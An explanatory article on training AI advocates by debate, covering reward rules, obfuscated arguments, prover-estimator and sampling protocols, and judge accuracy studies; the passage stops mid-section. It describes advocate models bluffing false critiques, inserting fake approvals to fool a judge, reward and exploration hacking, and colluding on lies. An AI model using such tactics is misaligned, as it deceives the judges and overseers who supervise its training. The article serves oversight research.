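# Training debate advocates to argue honestly, and how this shapes the evidence a judge receives

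## How a debate trains its advocates

Debate is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two models, the advocates, argue about an answer in front of a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model. The judge's verdict determines how training changes the advocates. Research papers also call the advocates debaters, provers or consultants. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

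*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI models. Researchers could already train a model by having people judge its behaviour, but this works only while the person can tell good behaviour from bad. On a hard enough question, a flaw may be too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point it out, but that model may be wrong too, so somebody has to check its criticism as well. Irving and colleagues wanted the two models to continue this exchange until they reached a point the person could judge.

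In the simplest version, both advocates see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each advocate tries to win.

Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train models, rather than to question finished ones. Once the model is in use, they would stop after the opening answers, because the argument that follows is there to train the model. They planned to train by self-play, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaZero. Copies of one model take both roles, so the opponent gets stronger as the model does, while the judge stays the same. Since human time is expensive, a model trained to predict people's verdicts could replace them in most debates.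 The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In their own experiment, two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. A search algorithm chose the pixels, so the experiment trained no advocates. Language models have since taken over the roles of advocate and judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, describes in detail a training run for such advocates.

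### From an answer to a weight update

The DeepMind run used reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a number called the reward for each response, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make responses with higher rewards more likely. One advocate, the proposer, wrote a solution, and the other, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob.

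One problem asked for every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. Alice answered 64 and 1/4, which is correct. Bob objected that she had contradicted herself about the case where the first term is zero, and therefore had not shown that these were the only solutions. The objection was false, because Alice had checked that case separately and rightly ruled it out. The judge, a smaller model, worked through the algebra and sided with Alice.

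A language model can give different verdicts on the same text, so Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each exchange and averaged the votes. If Alice gets six of the eight votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

The update needs something to compare that 0.75 with. The training program picks one turn in the exchange at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the model write several independent attempts at that turn. Each attempt then runs on to its own verdict. DeepMind keeps the rest of its algorithm private, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out a common published rule for using such a group. It scores attempt number i by its reward minus the average reward of all G attempts:

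Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

With four attempts at Alice's solution and an average reward of 0.625, made-up votes might give this:

| Alice's attempt | Votes for Alice | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.25 |

Training makes attempts 1 and 3 more likely and attempts 2 and 4 less likely. If the other three attempts had all won eight votes, the same 0.75 would have been below the average, and training would have made that attempt less likely. A common variant also divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards in the group.

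The rule gives every word of an attempt the same score. If a solution wins because of a sound derivation but also contains a confident, empty sentence, the update makes both more likely. Over many attempts, the effect on empty sentences should average out, provided that they don't sway the judge.

When the random pick falls on the critic's turn, Alice's correct solution stays fixed and Bob writes four critiques of it. If the judge gives Alice 8, 7, 6 and 3 of the eight votes, Bob's rewards are 0, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, which average 0.25. Only the last critique beats the average, so training makes only that one more likely, even though it turned five of the eight votes against a correct solution.

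This rule has no term for truth. The DeepMind reward also penalised badly formatted turns and overlong critiques, but not false statements. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers but kept them out of debate training, because debate is meant for tasks that have none. They used them only to measure the results and to train a comparison model, which received a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for any other, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In debate, truth can affect the reward only through the judge, which is instructed to decide whether Alice's final answer is correct, so the training rewards honesty only as far as the judge can recognise it.

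Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both advocates whenever both acted honestly. They decided against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to check the advocates against in advance, and two advocates who are rewarded together could agree on a consistent set of lies.

### What learns, what stays fixed, and what the judge can see

In the DeepMind run, training updated the advocates by changing their weights. The judge was frozen, meaning it took part without learning. The team expects a similar situation in practice, when a company uses last year's model to help train this year's.

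Alice and Bob were also a single model and differed only in their prompts, the written instructions each received. About half of each batch of training examples came from Alice's turn and half from Bob's, and all of them updated the same weights. Irving and colleagues had favoured shared weights because they keep the sides evenly matched. An advocate much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

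Before speaking, each advocate also wrote out its reasoning, which neither the judge nor the other advocate saw. An advocate can therefore conclude that a solution is sound and attack it anyway, and the judge has no direct way to find out. The 2018 proposal included the option of giving each advocate access to the other's internal activity from earlier turns. Irving and colleagues thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

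Many training runs penalise a model for drifting from its starting version. The model maximises its expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from the original ones. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. Exploiting a debate judge's errors is called judge hacking. Some recent training runs leave the penalty out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Because the penalty measures change from the starting model and not truth, it helps keep an advocate honest only to the extent that the starting model was honest.

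Reinforcement learning on debates takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes use best-of-N as a substitute. They sample N outputs from an unchanged model and keep the one the judge scores highest. This shows which tactics the reward favours, but it misses tactics that the model would almost never produce before training and that a long training run can reach in small steps.

To measure what the opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with a version that has no opponent, usually consultancy, in which a single advocate argues to the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned their consultant one of two rival statements. The judge questioned the consultant over several rounds and then chose between the statements. Carro and colleagues use this as a model of reinforcement learning from human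 feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training chatbots on people's judgements, in which one model produces an answer and nobody points out what is wrong with it. The DeepMind run used a simpler single-advocate baseline, in which Alice chose her own answer and the judge read her solution without asking questions. That setup is a form of RLAIF, which is RLHF with an AI model giving the feedback. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ask separately whether debate gives a weak judge a better reward signal than consultancy does, and whether it gives a better one than showing the judge the answer alone.

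### Right answers, right verdicts and faithful arguments

A debate can fail on one of three measures while succeeding on the others: whether the answer is correct, whether the verdict is correct, and whether the arguments represent the evidence faithfully. In the geometric-sequence debate, Alice's answer and the verdict were both right, but Bob's critique was a bluff. A tally of correct verdicts would count that debate as a success despite its false argument.

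Another problem from the same project went worse. A secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones, nine in all. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Late in training with no critic, Alice answered 128, when the correct count is 704. She assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, but it may already be typed, or may arrive after some of the others are finished. Her solution also included lines in which Bob and the judge seemed to approve her reasoning, and the real judge accepted the solution.

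In a third case, debate worked as intended. Alice's answer was wrong, but Bob identified the actual mistake, a minimum that the variables could never reach, and the judge ruled against her. Checking answers cannot catch a model that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Kenton and colleagues, who measured only whether the final answer matched, acknowledge that this can happen.

How much an unfaithful argument matters depends on the purpose of the training. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that DeepMind would keep only Alice's first answer when the model is in use. They compare Bob to a motivated defence attorney and accept that he may lie, as long as the pressure improves Alice's answers. This is reasonable if Alice's answer is the only product. But the judge computes Alice's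 reward after reading Bob, so a misleading critique can still corrupt her training signal, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton list the quality of Bob's critiques as perhaps their most pressing limitation. Faithfulness also matters to anyone who wants to read the transcript as evidence, whether or not it improves Alice's answers.

A faithful argument is accurate, sincere and balanced. It is accurate if each statement represents its source correctly, whether that is a document, an image or the other side's solution. Bob's claim that Alice had contradicted herself was inaccurate.

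Sincerity means that the advocate defends what it has most reason to believe, so a sincere advocate can still be wrong. Assigning a side can make sincerity impossible. Carro and colleagues, for example, ran their consultant once for each of the two rival statements, so it defended the false one in one run of every pair. The 2018 proposal avoided this by letting advocates choose their own answers, even the same answer. In the DeepMind setup, only Alice has that freedom, because Bob earns more only when the judge doubts her.

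Balance means that the selection of evidence does not mislead. In the 2018 pixel game, no player could misreport a pixel, but a dishonest player could choose true pixels that made one digit look like another. Irving and colleagues also give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. She may be sincere, and right about the ordinary service, but she leaves out the expedited service, which takes two weeks. Bob supplies that fact, and the judge now has a fair picture even though neither advocate set out to give one. Neither had to list Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures, because Irving and colleagues wanted a debate to follow the single line of argument that decides the question. A balanced exchange can therefore leave out most of what is true about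 the subject.

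## Why a reward for winning might favour honesty

Debate training rewards advocates for winning, so it can make them honest only if honest advocates win more often. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, where neither advocate can do better by changing only its own strategy, both would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. If an advocate's opponent can expose lies, the advocate loses whenever it lies and does better with a true answer that the opponent cannot refute. Training would then lead the advocate to the truth without anyone labelling answers as true or false.

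The argument rests on four premises:

- A lie has a flaw: any argument for a false answer contains a false statement or an invalid step.
- The opponent can find the flaw.
- The judge can recognise the flaw once the opponent has pointed it out.
- Training reaches the equilibrium instead of settling somewhere else.

Irving and colleagues gave an example that shows how the premises work together. The question is how many prime numbers lie below a large number, such as a million. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. These two claims fix the count for the upper half, so if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract a few counts and test whether one number is prime.

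They also proved that if both advocates play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The proof assumes that the advocates have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

### Whether every lie has a flaw

A wrong prime count must contain a false number somewhere, but arguments in ordinary language are less precise. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates in which people acted as the advocates and the judge. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. Barnes and Christiano added a cross-examination rule to prevent this.

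Not every protocol has such a rule. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that an advocate could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part might not notice. An advocate can also mislead using only true statements, so the opponent has no false statement to attack.

A true answer also needs an argument that the judge can follow, so an honest advocate can know the right answer and still lose. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often rightly 90% confident of an answer but could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from experience with many similar cases. Buhl and colleagues think this could be a particular problem in AI research, where a good researcher may struggle to defend a hunch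 about which plan is promising.

### When neither advocate can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted, so he has to do the counting himself. A real model has limited computing power, and it may be able to detect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both advocates can detect that its conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the flaw.

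They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest advocate says the number has smaller factors, and supports this with a fast test that detects non-primes without finding their factors. The dishonest advocate says it has none, picks a number X, and makes two claims: no factor lies below X, and none lies above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to factor a number far larger than anyone has publicly managed.

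Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge. The honest advocate could explain that factoring is hard, so a failure to find the factors proves little. They were more worried about physics. For every physics question they had been studying, they could apparently build an obfuscated argument indistinguishable from an honest one.

A dishonest advocate can pick a sub-claim that is probably true if the advocate's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the procedure. Because the advocate does not know which of its sub-claims are false, its opponent could read its private reasoning and still not find the flaw.

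The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. One honest physics argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The two sides' confidence in the individual claims at the ends of its branches differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%), and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest advocate.

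If obfuscation has no remedy, people can trust a debate only when the argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it fail. For a small argument, the advocates could write out every step and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read it all, with no need for a debate. This is infeasible for larger arguments because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long to write out when a person must be able to judge every step.

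### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol in which the opponent does not have to locate the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her argument into sub-claims. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely each is to be true, and Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. She will struggle to do that if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

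A debate on a yes-or-no question runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into sub-claims. An agreed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which sub-claims are true. The rule might require all of them, or only a majority.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. He can also say how they depend on each other, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
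5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the claim for the next round, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim directly.

Alice earns a small opening reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability. After that, each round tests whether Bob is consistent. The training program draws true-or-false values for the sub-claims from Bob's probabilities and applies the agreed rule to them. With k rounds still to come, Alice's reward is

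r = (1/ρ)ᵏ × a × (m − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and m is 1 if the claim comes out true in the draw and 0 otherwise. The value of a is +1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. Bob receives the negative of her reward. In the last round, the human verdict replaces m. The number ρ (rho) measures how fragile an argument the protocol allows.

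Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0.3 and Alice calls this too low. If his estimates for the sub-claims then imply a probability of 0.8, he has contradicted himself, and she earns 0.5 on average before the scaling by (1/ρ)ᵏ. If they still imply 0.3, she earns nothing in that round and pursues the sub-claim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. Eventually Bob must either contradict himself or have his estimate checked against a human's judgment. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Alice's gain at that point outweighs anything she lost earlier.

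Suppose instead that Alice's claim is false. It depends on a hundred sub-claims that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither advocate knows which. Bob can say that one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with his view that the main claim is false, and it gives each sub-claim a 99% probability of being true. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so she can show that Bob is wrong by only one percentage point. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to name the false sub-claim, and he would probably have lost.

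Bob can give the same reply to an honest Alice. Even if all hundred sub-claims are true, he can insist that one of them is false, and a verdict on any single sub-claim will be little evidence against him. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that does not depend on any one sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of error.

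Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. The majority disappears if a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, are wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. When a claim requires all of a hundred sub-claims to be true, a single error overturns it, and ρ is 100.

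Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice has a stable argument and can answer all of its sub-claims, honesty earns her a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the depth of the argument. They also prove that if she answers only some share of questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that limits her to roughly that share of the same amount. Only the first result requires stability, so an honest Alice with an unstable argument may lose a debate she should have won, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making an unstable argument.

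The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a single debate can still reward the wrong side. They also don't yet provide a practical training method. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has. The bound on his computation also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round, and with ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be small. With ρ at 4 and d at 3, it is 1/256, while the reward from the last round alone can be up to 1. The original proof of the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which a new version corrected in July 2026.

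### Catching a lie by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, simpler protocol in which Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and gives her own answer to each. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one until a human checks the last sub-claim.

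Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support a statistical assumption, when most do not. She must have misclassified at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single misclassified paper would overturn the majority. Bob points this out, and she loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

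This changes the premise that the opponent can find the flaw. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, and the rest depends on chance. Honesty also becomes a dominant strategy, meaning it is each advocate's best choice whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues argue that this difference makes their protocol easier to train, but they did not train any models to test the claim.

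A single debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false answer. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels of sub-claims, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so a few hundred repetitions would catch almost every false answer. Checking the whole argument, with 99 sub-claims at each step, would take almost a million human judgements.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement and not analyse how that judgement works. Judging a long chain of reasoning in which every link must hold still takes about as much work as checking every link, whether or not the chain is honest. Mathematical proofs have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that advocates could give those parts of an argument to a computer proof checker and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Both protocols therefore deal with obfuscated arguments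 by not rewarding fragile ones, but some true answers may have only fragile arguments to support them.

### Whether the judge recognises the flaw

A debate can narrow a dispute to one small claim, but the judge must still decide that claim correctly. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and the other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they disagree about a single logical inference, which the judge might be able to check without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and left the question of whether people can do it to experiments.

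They also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice's lie matches what the judge believes, Bob may point out the flaw and still lose. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, but not systematic errors like this one. Experiments are needed to find out how often judges side with the honest advocate.

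Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, found that even a few wrong verdicts can lead advocates to make many more mistakes. In their model, the advocates face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. For any number d, they construct a problem on which the best advocates make at most d mistakes under a perfect judge. If k verdicts are wrong, any advocates may make on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the true answer after every question except for k errors, the best methods make about k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. The result applies to specially built problems and the most harmful pattern of errors, so typical errors may do less harm.

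Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised the different objection that a judge who gives an honest opinion can still be a poor trainer. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and the advocates disagree about the sum of a long list. Alice says the sum is 92. Bob says it is 91, because the first half comes to 50 and the second to 41. The judge can't check either half. Early in training, the judge has no reason to believe either advocate, so Bob gains nothing by breaking up the sum.

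Late in training, the judge has learned that Alice is usually right and accepts her answer of 92 whatever Bob says, so the verdict no longer gives her a reason to stay honest. She has no reason to support her answer, because every further statement gives Bob something to attack. Even if Bob catches her in a false statement, the verdict may not change, since the error could be a slip that does not affect the total.

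One possible remedy is for the judge to follow a rule instead of giving an opinion. The judge would assume that an advocate could have defended any statement the opponent leaves unchallenged. Bob can then win by challenging one half of the sum, and then half of that, until only two numbers are left to add. But the assumption is false early in training, when the advocates are still bad at spotting errors, and only roughly true later.

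Prover-estimator debate and the sampling protocol avoid much of this problem, because human judgement settles only the last sub-claim and fixed rules settle everything else. Demski's objection applies more directly to free-form debates such as the DeepMind run, in which the judge itself assessed Alice's answer. That judge was frozen, so it could not learn to trust her as she improved, but a judge that was too trusting from the start would cause the same problem.

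### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would settle close to the honest equilibrium. They also described a possible failure in which advocates learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the next advocate that lies.

Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out what a developer would have to show. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The sketch makes three demands on debate training:

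- **Honesty.** When both advocates play their best strategies, no dishonest answer would earn more. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so sincerity alone is not enough.
- **Efficiency.** This must also hold for advocates with realistic computing power. In prover-estimator debate, Bob may need only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice.
- **Convergence.** Training must come close to a global equilibrium, in which neither advocate could gain much by switching to any other policy, however different.

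Convergence is the hardest of these to demonstrate. If more training brings little improvement, the advocates have settled into stable strategies, but perhaps not the honest equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. An advocate might, for example, never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning of them. One test they propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, they would count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

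They do not know how to reliably rule out exploration hacking. They also had no evidence that it is the main danger, or that the arguments in question would be stable, and they left those boxes in their diagram blank. They think nobody can yet make a strong safety argument this way. Even a finished argument would only limit the share of wrong answers, so they restrict it to settings where a few errors do little harm, and they have training continue while the system is in use.

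Prover-estimator debate aims for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her.

Lechner and colleagues show that advocates can fail to learn the truth even when a winning strategy for it exists. In their example, Alice answers one yes-or-no question and chooses between two arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the right answer, while the other leads the judge to accept whatever Bob says. Alice doesn't know which is which, so she tries combinations of answer and argument at random and keeps each one until it loses.

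Bob wants to minimise the number of debates he loses in the worst case. But in the worst case Alice has the unbeatable argument from the start and he loses every time, so by this standard all of his strategies are equally good, including agreeing with her. A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob agrees with her then, she wins every round and never changes. Over 100 rounds, the pair gives an average of at least 25 wrong answers, while Alice loses an average of no more than 1.5 debates.

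As a remedy, Lechner and colleagues propose measuring Bob by his regret, which counts only the debates he could have won. He then has to object, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5. Reinforcement learning would probably also push him to object, because it would reward him for each debate he won by doing so. The example is therefore a stronger warning about how theorists define good play than about how training would go.

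Another of their examples gives a reason to doubt that the advocates should be opponents. On most of its questions, Alice needs a particular argument to defend the true answer, but the right argument varies by question and she can only guess it. When she guesses wrong, Bob, as her opponent, can defeat the true answer. Opposed advocates can end up wrong on half of the questions, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. But Lechner and colleagues assume that the cooperating advocates both want the correct answer, and the training is meant to produce such advocates in the first place. Irving and colleagues had rejected joint rewards because two advocates could agree on a lie.

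### A first attempt with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. The prover and the estimator started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages that are often several thousand words long. Larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) served as the judge in place of a human, checking each final sub-claim several times and taking a majority vote.

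Guan and Hou followed the advice to update the estimator more often. They trained it in each of up to 100 iterations on the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability for a sub-claim and the truth according to the larger models. For example, a probability of 0.5 for a true sub-claim gives a score of 0.25. They updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, rewarding it for bringing out sub-claims on which the estimator was wrong and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers.

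Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, with the Brier score still fluctuating and the prover's reward staying near zero. The largest run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

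A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows part of the problem. The prover's first sub-claim did not represent the main claim, and its second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou describe the result as a collapse into uninformative strategies, and they blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They say the failure is not merely a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't settle this. The prover barely moved from its starting point, so it had not converged on a bad equilibrium. It was updated once every five iterations, which allowed at most about 20 updates in the main run. Guan and Hou also list the small models, the limited computing power and the unreliable verdicts as likely reasons for the failure. The larger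 models they tried are still small, and they trained those only briefly.

The theory also assumes a prover that can break a claim into relevant sub-claims and answer each of them. The prover in this experiment often could not, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the theorem's conditions hold. They do show that the protocol will not necessarily teach weak models the skills it depends on. The experiment also did not test obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and Guan and Hou built no arguments with hidden flaws. They suggest first training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then limiting the prover to a few fixed types of sub-claim, such as a quotation from the passage. They would introduce tests with hidden flaws only after both models had begun to learn.

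## How accurately judges reward the honest side

Each time the judge accepts a wrong answer, debate training makes similar answers more likely. To measure how often judges choose the correct answer, researchers have run debates between models not trained to debate, using questions with known answers.

### From a verdict to a number

The simplest reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which doesn't reflect how close the decision was. Suppose a judge model would accept a certain solution 75% of the time. The reward from a single verdict then has a standard deviation of 0.43. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts in the DeepMind run, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.15 if the verdicts are independent.

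A training program can also read the judge's probabilities directly. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so when the judge is about to name the winner, a single run might give 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities to pick the most persuasive of up to 16 arguments. This works only if the model's owner reveals the probabilities. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) could not get probabilities from their advocate model, so they asked it to name the most persuasive argument instead.

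A judge can also state how confident it is. Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after reading a debate. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. A training program could give confident verdicts more weight or drop the less confident ones, but a cutoff of 85 would have kept only 27.6% of the verdicts in this study.

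None of these methods corrects an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge model always accepts a certain misleading argument, all eight votes will be wrong. Adding other models helps less than expected because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, one of which found that nine leading AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

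### Judges who agree too easily or prefer longer arguments

AI judges often accept responses they should reject. Gupta and Joshi describe a test on mathematics problems in which a judge model accepted 33.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Some judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. When researchers trained a model against a judge that rewarded stock opening phrases, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

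A judge who accepts every answer gives an advocate no incentive to argue for the right one. In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, when a consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, the judge was about equally likely to believe the consultant whether that answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

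Khan and colleagues' consultancy results had a similar problem. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, their AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a better-calibrated judge before training the advocates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

Judges also tend to favour longer arguments. In early trials of the DeepMind run, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem. Alice then received almost no reward whether she was right or wrong, so she could not learn the difference from it. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Khan and colleagues had also set word limits. Their AI judges favoured arguments based on their position in the transcript,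 so the researchers had each debate judged twice, with the advocates' order reversed the second time.

### Hidden texts and shared problems

Most early experiments gave the advocates a text that the judge could not read. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped judges in this setting, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. A year later, Khan and colleagues got better results with AI advocates. Their questions were about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine.

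| How the judge answered | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 48% | 60% |
| After consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| After debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that when they selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues tested whether this carried over to other tasks. They used nine sets of questions. Some relied on an article hidden from the judge, while in others, such as mathematics and logic problems, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. When the article was hidden, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article worked better. On the other questions, debate beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When the judge was the same model as the advocates, debate made it less accurate.

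The two settings test different abilities. A judge who cannot see the story has to guess without help, but a genuine quotation may settle the question. Much of the improvement comes from receiving evidence, which the judge only has to understand. On a shared problem, the judge already has all the evidence, so the advocates can only add reasoning. That helps if the judge can check the reasoning, but it can also lead the judge to abandon a right answer. Success with hidden texts is therefore weak evidence that a judge could supervise a model that reasons better than the judge.

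### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used only shared problems. These were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Hidden tests for the programming problems and exact target grids for the puzzles showed whether the judge was right.

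The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), or a debate between the proposer and a critic. Nobody had to defend an assigned answer. The critic read the proposer's answer and said whether it agreed, then both made two rounds of speeches.

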